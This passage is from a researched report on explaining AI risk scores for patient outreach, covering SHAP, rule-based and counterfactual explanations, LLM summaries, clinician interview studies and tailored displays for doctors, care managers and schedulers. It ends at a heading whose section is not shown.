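The credits also depend on whom the software compares the patient with. If it compares her with people who have repeated emergency visits but live with someone, the starting risk is 14%. Her visits then get no points, because the comparison patients have them too, and living alone gets all 10 points of the rise to 24%. Living alone is now the main reason for her score, although neither she nor the model has changed. The first comparison explains why her risk is higher than that of someone with neither factor, and the second explains why it is higher than that of frequent emergency patients who live with someone.

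*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) openly specifies a reference individual with whom the patient is compared. Other software uses an average over many patients, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this average may not resemble any typical case. Staff need to see the comparison on the screen, because "lives alone +10" means little without it.

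Many real tools divide up log-odds instead of percentage points, which can also confuse people. A 24% risk means odds of 24 to 76, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −1.15. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, adds up log-odds before converting them into a probability, so its attributions are usually in log-odds. On this scale, the patient's visits receive 1.48 and living alone receives 0.54. Adding 0.54 would raise a 4% risk to about 6.7% but a 40% risk to about 53%, so staff cannot read it as a fixed number of percentage points.

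Staff usually see attributions as a bar chart, with one colour for data that raised the score and another for data that lowered it. Even a chart in percentage points needs careful wording. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives an example in which one patient's data lowered the predicted risk by about 19 percentage points, and describes the result as about 36% lower than the average patient's risk. Both figures can be correct if the average risk was about 53%, but a busy reader could easily take them for two different results.

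### Why the same score can come with different reasons

An attribution describes how the model calculated a score, not what makes a patient ill. The 6 points for living alone do not mean that the woman's risk would fall by 6 points if someone moved in with her. People who live alone may also be older or poorer, and the model may be using living alone as a stand-in for age or poverty. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may assume a cause where the software has found only a correlation. For the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk, an attribution would correctly have listed asthma as a reason for the low score, but a doctor who read it as a cause would have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

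When several pieces of data carry the same information, how credit is divided among them is partly arbitrary. Suppose a clinic records emergency visits, ambulance journeys and emergency bills, and the three always occur together. A model that uses only the visits gives the visits all 14 points. A second model that spreads the same weight evenly over the three makes identical predictions for every patient, but gives each about 4.7 points. Living alone still has 6 points, so it becomes the top reason. Developers can avoid this by adding together the credits of related data before the software ranks the reasons.

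The software must also fill in values for the data it leaves out of each group. The "observational" version of the method takes these values from patients who resemble this one in the remaining data, while the "interventional" version takes them from patients in general. The observational version can give credit to something the model never uses if it is correlated with something the model does use. The interventional version avoids this fault but may test the model on improbable combinations, such as six ambulance journeys and no emergency visits.

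The reasons can also vary by chance. A model with 100 inputs has far too many possible groups of inputs for a computer to try them all. Exact shortcuts exist for some models, including those made of decision trees, but general-purpose software tries only a random sample of the groups. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs can give substantially different reasons for the same case, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Its opening example is a refused loan, but people use the same software to explain health scores.

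The paper also found that the top-ranked reasons can change even when the sizes of the credits look stable, which matters if a screen shows only the top three reasons. A buyer can ask the vendor to run the explanations twice for the same 200 patients and count how many patients keep the same three reasons.

Switching methods can change the reasons too. LIME, an alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, gets the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* cites earlier studies in which different methods gave substantially different reasons for the same prediction. Because each method has its own definition of a reason, a clinic cannot resolve these differences by collecting more data on its patients.

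### Rules linked to something a care manager can do

Gang Luo, a biomedical informatics researcher at the University of Washington, designed a method for care managers. In *A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches*, Luo and Sward (2017) point out that care managers often make decisions about patients they have never met, whose records may run to hundreds of pages. The reason for a high risk may also be a combination of facts, as in their example of a patient who had at least two urgent visits for asthma last year and lives 15 miles or more from the doctor.

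The method uses two separate models. The first makes the predictions and can be as complicated as its developers like. The second only explains them, using if-then rules drawn from past records. Luo, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Explaining Machine Learning Prediction Results on Asthma Hospital Visits*, tested the method at Intermountain Healthcare, a large health system in Utah and Idaho. There, the first model predicted whether a patient would have an emergency visit or hospital stay for asthma in the following year.

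The software first divided numbers, such as counts of visits, into ranges. It then searched for combinations of up to five facts that together applied to at least 0.2% of the patients who had the outcome. The share of all patients fitting a combination who had the outcome is called its confidence, and the software kept a combination as a rule only if its confidence was at least 50%. This produced 559,834 rules, and removing those that added little to a shorter rule left 132,816. An asthma specialist then ruled out facts that could not plausibly raise the risk, which left 124,506 rules, and attached suggested actions to the remaining facts. The specialist finished within a day.

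When the predictive model marks a patient as high-risk, the software displays the rules that the patient fits and the actions linked to them. The model marked about 1,930 patients as high-risk and was correct for 436 of them. The rules could explain 391 of those 436 correct predictions (89.7%), which Luo and colleagues consider high enough for routine use. The 89.7% does not cover the other roughly 1,490 warnings, which were false alarms. A care manager cannot tell in advance which warnings are correct, and a false alarm may come with equally convincing reasons.

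On average, each patient whose prediction the rules could explain fitted 974 rules, most of which repeated the same 20 or so facts in different combinations. Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, developed a way to choose the best three rules and showed the results for eight patients in Seattle's UW Medicine system. One patient's top rule was seven or more emergency visits for asthma in the past year. Of the 51 past patients who fitted that rule, 39 had the predicted outcome. The next rule combined a large number of asthma diagnoses with no outpatient visits. The action linked to it was to make sure the patient had a primary care provider and to encourage regular appointments. None of the rules included the fact that this patient was homeless, but the pattern gave a care manager good reason to ask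 about the patient's circumstances.

The software chooses the first rule for its confidence, its shortness, and how many patients with the outcome it covers. For later rules, it gives new information fifty times as much weight as any of these. This gives staff a varied list, but some of the rules have little evidence behind them. For another patient, two of the rules were each based on 19 past patients, 12 of whom had the outcome. With so few people, the true share with the outcome could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. It is probably below the observed 63%, because the software picked these rules from a huge number of candidates.

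Some facts in the rules are also of little use to the person making the call. Several of the Seattle rules included the patient's race or single status. In Utah, the suggested action for a patient from a poor neighbourhood was to provide living wage programmes there, which a care manager cannot do alone.

The method's most basic limit is that its rules are separate from the model that scores the patients. Two patients can fit the same rule while the model marks only one of them as high-risk, because the other has data that lower the score. Luo and colleagues call this a paradox and explain that it is not a malfunction. But a care manager with one place left on a programme could not tell from the rule why the model scored one patient higher than the other.

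Setting up the method also takes expert work. It has five settings, and an expert often needs several months to find good values for a new set of data, according to Luo, Stone and colleagues (2021) in *Using Computational Methods to Improve Integrated Disease Management*. They planned to automate this step and to test how such warnings affect clinicians' decisions.

### Comparing the patient with typical patients

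A tool can also explain a prediction by pointing to similar people. In *Learning Patient Engagement in Care Management*, Das and Chen (2019) tried this with records from a not-for-profit US health network. They wanted to predict which patients would take part in a care programme and which would meet the goals that care managers set for them.

Their software first learned a measure of similarity that placed patients with the same outcome close together and patients with different outcomes far apart. It then sorted the patients into five groups and, in each group, picked the 20 patients with good outcomes who were nearest the centre. Before making a call, a care manager could look up the patient's group and see what was associated with success among its typical members. In one group, for example, patients responded better to calls on Tuesdays.

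Das and Chen's conclusion that these explanations did not reduce the performance of their predictions holds for only some of their results. When the software used typical patients to predict who would meet a goal, its accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. But for programmes that helped people move from hospital to home, accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. The new model identified only 65% of the patients who took part, while the ordinary model identified them all. About 68% of patients in these programmes took part, so predicting that everyone would take part would have been right almost as often as the new model. If staff called the patients most likely to take part first, the new model would move a third of the willing patients down the list.

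The ordinary model's 96% may be too high. The data Das and Chen extracted included the number of days a patient had spent in the programme, which nobody knows before the first call. Their typical patients also all had good outcomes, so a care manager would have no failures to compare them with.

### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation states how the score would differ if something about the patient were different. The software changes one or more pieces of data and recalculates the score, usually looking for the smallest change that brings it below a chosen level. The invented patient's risk would fall from 24% to 6% without the repeated emergency visits, or to 14% if she lived with someone. These falls of 18 and 10 points add up to 28, although her risk is only 20 points above that of someone with neither factor. The total is higher because the extra risk from having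 both factors disappears when either is removed, so it is counted in both falls. The numbers in a counterfactual may therefore differ from those in a SHAP chart shown beside it.

The woman cannot undo last year's emergency visits, so a caller cannot suggest anything to her based on the first statement. Treatment can change other factors, such as blood pressure, but when the software lowers the blood pressure figure, it calculates the score of a similar patient whose pressure is lower. Lowering this patient's pressure may have a different effect. The cut-off for the contact list also depends on how many people the clinic can call. If it can call 200 and enough other patients become more ill, the woman could drop off the list while her score stays at 24%.

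There is little evidence on how clinicians regard these statements. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes a pilot in which 10 clinicians reviewed three anonymised cases. They saw SHAP charts, LIME explanations and statements such as one that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce risk by 15%. It is unclear from that statement whether the 15% is a relative reduction or a number of percentage points. The clinicians gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a SHAP chart of the most important factors across all patients. LIME received 3.1, and some found it too technical. The SHAP chart they preferred is a tool-level explanation, so it could not have shown them why any of the three patients had a high score. The ratings also show only which explanations the clinicians liked, not whether they would have made better decisions with them.

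### Summaries written by language models

A language model can put the reasons into plain prose in two ways. It can reword results it is given from a method such as SHAP, and a reader can then check the words against the numbers. Or it can use the patient's notes to write a plausible account of the risk, but then it has no access to the calculation behind the score, even if the prompt includes the score.

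The woman's notes might mention her husband's death in March, and the summary might then read, "High risk because of repeated emergency visits and isolation since her husband died." If the risk model has no data on bereavement, the death contributed nothing to the 24%, and the summary is wrong to give it as a reason. A care manager would still want to know about the death before calling, so the screen could list the reasons for the score separately from other important facts in the record.

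Researchers described this danger before language models were widely used. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports Babic and colleagues' argument that reasons produced after the fact give people a false impression that they understand a model, which the researchers call "ersatz understanding". A well-written paragraph could plausibly strengthen that impression more than a bar chart would.

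Developers can test a summary by changing a fact it gives as a reason and recalculating the score. Removing the husband's death from the woman's data would leave her score at 24%, while removing the repeated emergency visits would lower it to 6%. If several pieces of data carry the same information, developers should change them together, because changing only one may understate how much that information affects the score.

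### Simpler models or better tests

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build readable models from the start instead of adding explanations to models nobody can read. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong or incomplete somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. For example, nobody could work out from the invented patient's 14 and 6 points that living alone adds 2 points for some people and 10 for others.

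Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as diagnoses and visits. Readable models also let staff combine the score with what they know about the patient. If a patient has 2 points for living alone and a nurse knows that the patient's daughter has just moved in, the nurse can subtract those points.

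Complicated models sometimes predict better than models that staff can read. The Intermountain model ranked asthma patients more accurately than earlier published models, but many of those used fewer than ten pieces of data, so the comparison does not show that a readable model with the same data would have done worse. A clinic can check this by building a points score from the same records and including it in the local accuracy test. If the points score predicts almost as many admissions as the complicated model, the clinic can decide whether predicting the few extra admissions justifies using a model that staff cannot read.

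The philosopher Alex London objects more generally that doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works but reasonably use it if the evidence shows that it does, so accuracy should matter most. *"Just" accuracy?* takes this argument seriously but replies that fair procedures require explanations when an algorithm helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A place on a care management programme is one such resource. Readability alone would not make the allocation fair, though. A simple points score that predicted cost would still have underestimated the needs of Black patients, although seeing the word "cost" on the screen might have led someone to question it sooner.

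Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a different conclusion from Rudin's. They describe how current explanation methods can fail in decisions about individual patients, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Until better methods exist, they recommend thorough testing, both on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people hope explanations will provide. The algorithm that predicted cost supports their view, because only a comparison of groups revealed its fault.

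Others think this gives up too much. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the criticisms but defend the use of explanations in clinical work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out arguments from both sides, including a comparison with the ideal gas law. That law simplifies how real gases behave and still helps people understand them, so a simplified account of a model could do the same. The comparison is only partly convincing, because physicists know when the gas law fails, but a nurse looking at three reasons from SHAP can't tell whether a second run would produce the same three.

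For outreach, a better reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that testing evaluates the list as a whole and cannot catch a mistake in one patient's record. A nurse who reads "six emergency visits since June" may notice that the visits belong to another patient with the same name. Zhang and Luo describe a patient whose problem list recorded asthma as minor, although the rules showed repeated diagnoses, some severe. Displaying the underlying facts with their dates would help staff find such errors, and would not require estimating how many points each fact added to the score.

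## What doctors, nurses and care managers need beside a patient's name

Clinical staff who review a contact list also use what they know about the patients, and this often determines whom they choose. *Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management* (2015) reports on 20 interviews at a large health system in eastern Massachusetts, each with a primary care doctor and the nurse care manager who reviewed the list with that doctor. An algorithm had used a year of insurance claims to mark about 5% of patients as possibly high-risk. Each pair received 1 to 39 names, with each patient's chronic conditions, use of health services and a score predicting future medical costs. The pair could accept patients for the care management programme or turn down those they judged not high-risk or already getting enough care. Overall, clinicians accepted about 61% of the listed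 patients.

The interviewers asked the pairs what made a patient high-risk and which patients they had removed. These are the main considerations that came up:

| Consideration | Interviews that raised it (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Severity and combination of illnesses | 20 |
| Home and social circumstances | 20 |
| Ability to understand medical instructions and find the right service | 17 |
| Coping skills and anxiety about health | 13 |
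| Frailty, risk of falling or advanced age | 12 |
| Whether patients recognise how ill they are | 11 |
| Money, including unstable housing and long-term unemployment | 7 |

Insurance claims and health records do not routinely cover family support or how well a patient understands instructions. Yet in 18 interviews, clinicians treated a lack of family or social support as a reason to accept someone, and in 15 they mentioned an unstable home, with problems ranging from addiction to a spouse's recent death. The invented patient whose husband died in March would therefore have had a stronger claim to a place because of his death, which was not reflected in her risk score.

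The clinicians also considered whether the programme could help the patient. Almost half thought that people who already managed their own care well might gain little. Many would include anxious patients who often rang the practice, partly because a care manager could reassure them without using up limited office time. Some left out people whose main problem was psychiatric illness or substance use, because they believed the programme lacked the resources to help. If that belief was wrong, a short on-screen description of what the programme offers could correct it.

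These interviews are good evidence that lists lack information clinicians rely on, but they don't show whether clinicians choose the right patients, because nobody followed up the patients removed from the lists. The health system's leaders picked the interviewees, who may have been unusually keen on the programme. The counts show how many interviews raised a subject, not how many patients it kept on or off the list.

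### Searching the record of a patient nobody on the team has met

The doctors in Massachusetts could draw on years of contact with their patients. Care managers often lack that knowledge, so if the tool doesn't explain a score, they have to search the patient's record for the reasons. Luo and Sward mention that counting events such as urgent visits by hand is a tedious part of this search.

A search may also miss the most useful sign if that sign is a trend. *Using Temporal Features to Provide Data-Driven Clinical Early Warnings* (Luo, Stone and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient with asthma who, over a year, collects less and less preventive steroid medicine compared with the medicine that relieves attacks, although no single prescription looks alarming. Timing matters too, because a call that could have helped a few weeks earlier may come too late for someone who will be in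 hospital next week. The paper is a research plan, and it argues for showing trends and suggested actions but had not tested them. It proposed to measure whether this information made clinicians more willing to accept a warning and how they rated the resulting care plans.

Sentara Health, which runs 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, has tried to shorten the search with AI summaries. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes how Sentara built a tool for case managers, who arrange patients' care after a hospital stay, with Regard, an AI company whose software its doctors already used. The first version summarized the patient's history, risk factors and current condition. During the pilot, case managers asked for a second summary covering only the last 24 hours. Sentara reports that staff now use this one most, especially on Mondays, to catch up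 after the weekend.

Case managers can also type questions about the patient in ordinary language. The answers link to the original entries in the record, so a nurse who reads that a patient has fallen twice can check the source. The links help staff find statements that the record does not support, but not important facts that the summary left out. The tool gives staff information about the patient, whereas a patient-level explanation tells them why the patient received a particular risk score.

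The figures on the tool's effects come from Sentara. It says more than 90% of about 250 hospital case managers use the tool regularly. From pilot data, it estimates that using the tool throughout its hospitals and clinics could save nearly 90,000 working hours and almost $5 million in labour costs. The pilot most relevant to outreach involved case managers for patients outside hospital. Between April and June 2026, the number of patients they managed rose by nearly 20% and their contacts with patients rose by 6%. Both fell back towards their earlier levels after Sentara withdrew the tool while it considered a wider rollout.

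Sentara's chief health information officer calls that reversal his strongest evidence. It is more persuasive than the rise alone, but the pilot was small and TechTarget mentions no comparison group, so a seasonal change in workload could have produced the same pattern. The figures count only how many patients were managed, and Sentara is still studying whether patients do better.

### How to use a score matters more than how it works

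*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI specialists. The clinicians cared more about how to interpret a result and act on it than about how the model worked. They wanted to know when the tool applied, where it was weak and how much weight to give it against their own judgment. The AI specialists put more emphasis on accuracy statistics and technical settings.

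*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* drew on the same 16 interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In that earlier analysis, clinicians asked for a good deal of detail about the training data so they could judge whether the patient in front of them resembled the people the model had learned from. Because their purpose was practical, this does not necessarily contradict the later paper. One gave the example of a tool that does not apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30. A line beside the name, such as "not tested on patients under 40", would let a care manager make that judgment faster than a description of the data would.

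Several clinicians also wanted to know how many patients the training data included, because they associated large numbers with reliability. That can mislead them, since more records do not correct a poor choice of outcome to predict, such as cost.

All eight Dutch clinicians worked in specialist hospitals, and 18 others had declined the invitation. *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* (Arakelyan, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers a setting closer to outreach. It reports interviews with 30 Scottish professionals, including GPs, nurses and social workers, about predicting which patients with several long-term conditions would come to harm. The professionals wanted clearer guidance on how to respond to a prediction, more attention to patients' social circumstances, and no extra work. One GP said that predictions would only burden struggling practices unless they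 came with help in managing them.

Another GP described checking a frailty score that software had calculated from patients' records. The software rated 40 patients as severely frail, but when the GP assessed them with two other frailty measures, only about eight probably were. The GP thought the software gave too much weight to age and the number of illnesses, and so overestimated the frailty of people who were managing their illnesses well. This is one doctor's account, but it shows why staff ask what a label such as "severely frail" is based on before they ring anyone.

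Staff still need guidance after they decide to contact a patient. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians commonly asked for advice on what to say to patients, including talking points. Some worried that colleagues without enough training would misread a result or overreact in a way that stigmatised the patient. One health system explained its models on a card for team meetings instead of giving further training, which some clinicians found insufficient. At another, many case managers felt their training had prepared them well, but less experienced ones wanted more.

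A simpler result may suit some staff better. *Designing a Clinical Decision Support Tool That Leverages Machine Learning* describes work with case managers who had no professional licence and followed up with people at risk of suicide in a Native American community. They wanted a prompt, highly trustworthy yes-or-no answer to guide the care they gave. But a yes-or-no answer hides how close someone is to the cut-off, and two people with almost identical scores can get opposite results.

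### Agreement, novelty and the wish to check

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff thought of tools that explained their predictions. Staff mostly used the explanations to check whether a prediction made sense. They also wanted information they could act on, and many found SHAP charts hard to read. The review left out primary and community care, so it covers few people who work from contact lists.

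In one study, hospital dietitians used a score to find malnourished patients. Like outreach staff, they had to choose whom to see. Some said the score identified patients they would otherwise not have seen until the sixth day. But one complained that it sometimes flagged patients with a high body mass index, whom she did not suspect of malnutrition and who could have waited. She may have been right, but heavy people can be malnourished too, and dietitians working without a score may be most likely to overlook them.

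Clinicians want conflicting things from a risk tool. They more readily accept a prediction that agrees with their own view, according to Van Dort and colleagues, but some of the people Mingels and colleagues studied saw little value in a tool that only repeated a clinician's reasoning. A tool adds most when it picks a patient the clinician would have passed over, which is also when the clinician is most likely to reject it. Facts that staff can check are especially useful in these cases. A nurse who doubts a score can look up three emergency visits at another hospital, but she can't check "emergency visits +14".

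### Which formats staff prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed four kinds of explanation to 32 clinical workers in the United States, most of them nurses. The explanations were for a model that used admission notes to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. Fifteen participants liked written reasons best, and 12 preferred LIME, which highlighted the words in the note that had pushed the prediction up or down. Nobody put the other highlighting method first, and 21 people complained that its highlights were irrelevant, some citing words such as "of" and "with". Examples of similar past patients came last for use in real clinical work, but more participants said the examples increased their trust than said this about either highlighting method.

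This preference for prose should be treated with caution. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, wrote the reasons from the admission note and the outcome, without access to the risk model's calculation. Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that no example contained obvious mistakes, so participants never saw a fluent explanation that was plainly wrong, as staff using such a tool every day eventually would. Several participants asked for safeguards, including confidence levels and references to clinical guidelines.

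The findings also differ on length. Participants in this survey generally wanted more highlighted words, more similar patients and more reasons, while hospital staff in the review preferred short explanations they could take in quickly. The Dutch interviews suggest a compromise in which staff see a summary first and can open the details. Of three sample documents about a model, the interviewees liked the first page of the "Model Facts" label best, though they still wanted information about the training data.

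### Asking the tool a question

Conversational tools let staff ask for those details in a chat box. A nurse can ask why a patient's score is high or what it would be without the emergency visits, and software runs the calculation. *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* gives examples of a clinician asking which data a heart disease score uses, whose records its developers trained it on and why it produced a particular prediction. This would let a care manager look up parts of the tool-level explanation when a patient's score seems odd.

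*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts, both of which explained the same heart disease model with the same methods. Five people with healthcare backgrounds, several of them students, answered similar questions with each. Four of the five correctly identified the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction when they used the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead gave the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the screen showed both rankings side by side. A care manager who made this mistake could call a patient about a problem that had little to do with that patient's score.

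The assistant caused a different misunderstanding, as one participant thought the language model running the chat also made the predictions. Participants rated the assistant as easier to use and clearer, but their typical trust ratings were the same, and all three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two. The study recruited ten people and excluded half, mainly because their answers showed signs of improper AI use, so its results can only suggest what to test next.

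The assistant's design removes the common danger of a language model misquoting a score. The model chooses which calculation to run but never receives the patient's data or the result, which the software displays in a fixed template. The model can still choose the wrong calculation or the wrong patient. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 turns of conversation, and the models chose correctly in 72% to 90% of them. When a question did not specify the patient, some models picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. A nurse working from a contact list could therefore receive an accurate explanation of another patient's score, so every answer should show the patient's name and the calculation used.

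### A specification for the screen

The table lists seven items for clinical users, based on these findings. The examples are about the invented woman who lives alone and has a 24% risk of an unplanned admission.

| Item | What staff might see | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time window | "Unplanned hospital admission within 12 months: 24%" | Staff cannot interpret the number without it |
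| Recent change | "Three emergency visits since June, none in the year before" | An argument by Luo and colleagues; Sentara's report of heavy use |
| A few reasons staff can act on | "Repeated emergency visits; lives alone" | Preferences of hospital staff |
| Date and source of each fact | "Visits: hospital record, yesterday. Lives alone: clinic form, 14 April" | Reports of outdated data; a feature of Sentara's tool |
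| What the tool cannot see | "No data on family help or care from other services" | Interviews showing that clinicians use these facts |
| Suggested next step | "Ask what led to the visits and whether she has a regular doctor" | Preferences in the Scottish, Dutch and hospital studies |
| A way to record disagreement | "Not high-risk", "needs already met" or "wrong information" | Mainly argument; the Massachusetts programme used the first two |

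Most of this evidence comes from staff saying what they wanted. The studies did not test whether the items led staff to contact patients who would benefit more. There is stronger evidence that the problems exist, such as missing information on home life or data that arrive late, than that any particular display solves them.

Dates are useful because a model may calculate a score before important information reaches the record, as some dietitians found. Facts should also appear in the units that staff use. One participant in the chat study worked in Estonia, where doctors measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen. The participant had to convert the figures to understand them.

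The line about the information the tool lacks may work better as a question. The Dutch clinicians thought people would skip or forget disclaimers, and they disagreed about whether pop-up warnings would help. Staff who are asked "Does anyone help her at home?" can supply the missing fact, and the next person who deals with the patient can then see it. The health system would have to decide who may see these answers, since privacy is one reason such details often stay out of the record.

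The husband's death played no part in the score, so it belongs under a separate heading such as "Also in the record". The suggested next step also needs a label if it was written for a whole category of patients. Otherwise, a nurse may mistake it for advice written for this woman.

Staff who disagree with the list need more than one button, because they object for different reasons. "Not high-risk" is a judgment about the score, while "needs already met" can be true of a patient whose score is accurate. If the software records both as "declined", a manager cannot tell whether to check the model or change what the programme offers. Staff also need a way to add a patient who is missing from the list and record why.

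### What a doctor can add and a care manager has to find out

The Massachusetts study interviewed doctors and care managers together, so its results cannot show where their needs differed. They differ most clearly in what they already know about the patient. A doctor who has looked after a woman for ten years does not need a summary of her history, but may not know about her visits to another hospital. The doctor needs to see quickly what is new and whether the score applies to a patient like her.

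Doctors also have information that no list contains. One GP told Arakelyan and colleagues about judging frailty by how well-kept patients looked, how they walked into the room, and whether they were breathless or needed a stick. A care manager on the phone cannot see any of this, so she needs a short account of the patient's history, the names of other professionals already involved, the home circumstances and a reason for calling that she can explain. A care manager based in the doctor's practice may already know some of this, but one who works for an insurer may know none of it.

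Some clinicians change the data they enter into a tool to reflect what they know about the patient. One Dutch clinician described entering an age of 70 for an 80-year-old patient who seemed unusually fit. The tool then gives the prediction for an average 70-year-old with the same other data, which may not be right for a fit 80-year-old. With a contact list, the doctor could instead leave the score unchanged and record "fitter than her age suggests" as a reason for disagreeing with it, so that the care manager can see both.

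What staff need also depends on how familiar they are with prediction models. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, one of the 16 studies in the hospital review, reports on focus groups with 21 doctors, nurses and other critical care staff. Those with detailed knowledge of such models wanted to know how developers had built the study's model and how it compared with existing ones. Staff with basic knowledge mainly wanted to know how well it performed and whether its predictions fitted what they knew from clinical work. A doctor who helps to approve tools may therefore want far more detail than their colleagues do.

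Staff do not always agree on who should act on a score. In Scotland, a social worker expected primary care teams to assess risk as part of their normal work, and a hospital specialist thought GPs were best placed but might not agree. GPs said they lacked the capacity. If the doctor and the care manager see the same name but not whose turn it is to act, each may assume the other will ring. One solution is to send the doctor two questions with a deadline: does the patient already have enough support, and is there any reason not to call? The care manager then sees those answers at the top of the record and her own name beside the next step.

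## What schedulers, call staff and community health workers need

The person calling the patient often has no clinical training, so an explanation written for a doctor suits them badly. A doctor who reads "water tablets uncollected since July" can judge whether it matters. She may, for example, have stopped the tablets herself. A scheduler can't check whether it matters and may not be allowed to see the information. The scheduler also has to speak as soon as the patient answers, without the time a doctor has to think the case over.

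There is little direct evidence about what these staff need. Laverty and colleagues watched clerical staff work through a contact list in the English hospital trust. Several teams have studied community health workers in India, but those workers were using other kinds of AI tools. Much of the rest is reasoning from what the job requires.

### What the English callers lacked

The trust gave its staff an hour of drop-in training, written procedures and a telephone script. The training covered the new software but not how to talk to patients. The script included questions about what help patients needed to attend, but most staff did not use it. Some called it "corporate" and felt that it ignored their experience. Most calls were quick reminders, a few as short as 20 seconds, so patients who needed transport had to bring it up themselves.

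Callers therefore first need to know the purpose of the call. "Remind her about Tuesday" and "find out whether anything will stop her coming" lead to different conversations, and the staff defaulted to the one they knew.

Callers also need to know what they are allowed to do. When one patient asked for transport, the caller had to consult a manager, who decided that the patient must arrange their own or ring back to change the appointment. Some callers could not rebook anyone and had to pass each request to another team. They felt they were the wrong people for the work, and an on-screen explanation would not have solved that.

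Callers need a way to report errors in the list because patients often know that it is wrong. Some patients in the trust had already confirmed through an app, and others had tried to cancel by phone or email without success. If callers can record "already confirmed" or "cancelled last week", patients avoid another call and the manager can see how often these errors occur.

During a call about an appointment, a patient may also mention chest pain or say that she can't see the point of going on. Staff who make these calls need a short list of such signs, written by clinicians in the words patients use, and a phone number that a nurse will answer. This recommendation is based on reasoning, since the English study did not examine emergencies.

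A Brazilian study gives some support for keeping the display short. Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, interviewed nine people at a telemedicine company, including four technicians who perform medical tests. None of the nine thought a model card would help a technician spot a poor-quality heart tracing while the patient was still there. Almost all thought a picture with the important part highlighted would be best for technicians. A technician can look at that part and repeat the test, but a scheduler has nothing similar to inspect, so the study supports a short display more than any particular format.

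### One patient explained three ways

The invented widow with a 24% risk of an unplanned admission shows how the explanations can differ. Suppose she also has heart failure, began taking an antidepressant in April and is hard of hearing. Her doctor has known her for ten years. The scheduler has to book a phone appointment for her with the care manager, a nurse called Reed.

| | Doctor | Care manager | Scheduler |
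|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "24% risk of an unplanned admission within 12 months" | The same | Nothing |
| Reasons | "Three emergency visits since June, two at another hospital; lives alone" | The same, with dates and sources | Nothing |
| Also in the record | "Water tablets uncollected since July" | "Heart failure; tablets uncollected since July; husband died in March; antidepressant since April; hard of hearing" | "Hard of hearing. Ask for her by name and for nobody else" |
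| Task | "Does she already have enough support? Is there any reason not to call?" | "Doctor agrees to contact. Ask what led to the visits and who helps at home" | "Offer a 30-minute call with Nurse Reed this week. You can book it or offer a home visit" |
| If something is wrong | "Not high-risk", "needs already met" or "wrong information" | The same, plus "urgent: contact doctor" | "Wrong number", "already has a nurse" or "does not want calls". If she sounds breathless or distressed, transfer her to the duty nurse |

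The doctor's version leaves out the heart failure, the antidepressant and the husband's death because the doctor already knows about them. A locum who had never met the patient would need the care manager's version. The care manager doesn't need the doctor's two questions because she has the answer. Neither version includes "emergency visits +14" because it would not help anyone decide what to do.

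The scheduler's version leaves out most of the full explanation. About three in four patients with a score of 24% will not have an unplanned admission within the year. A scheduler who told the patient that she was at high risk of going into hospital might frighten her and could not answer her next question. The scheduler also doesn't need to know about her heart failure or antidepressant to book the call. A stranger who phones and mentions that she lives alone could sound like a fraudster.

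Leaving out the husband's death is harder to justify, because a scheduler who asked to speak to him would distress the patient. The instruction to ask only for her prevents this without revealing the reason. The scheduler could honestly answer "why are you calling me?" by mentioning the emergency visits, but two were at another hospital, and the patient may not know that the clinic has heard about them. Nurse Reed is better placed to raise them.

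The scheduler still needs something truthful to say. She could say, "Our clinic uses a computer program to look for patients who might benefit from extra support, and your doctor agreed that we should offer it to you. I don't have your medical details, but Nurse Reed can explain. You're free to say no, and it won't affect your other care." Saying that the call is routine, or that the clinic picked the patient at random, would be easier but false. The clinic should test the wording with patients before using it.

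### What the "minimum necessary" rule requires

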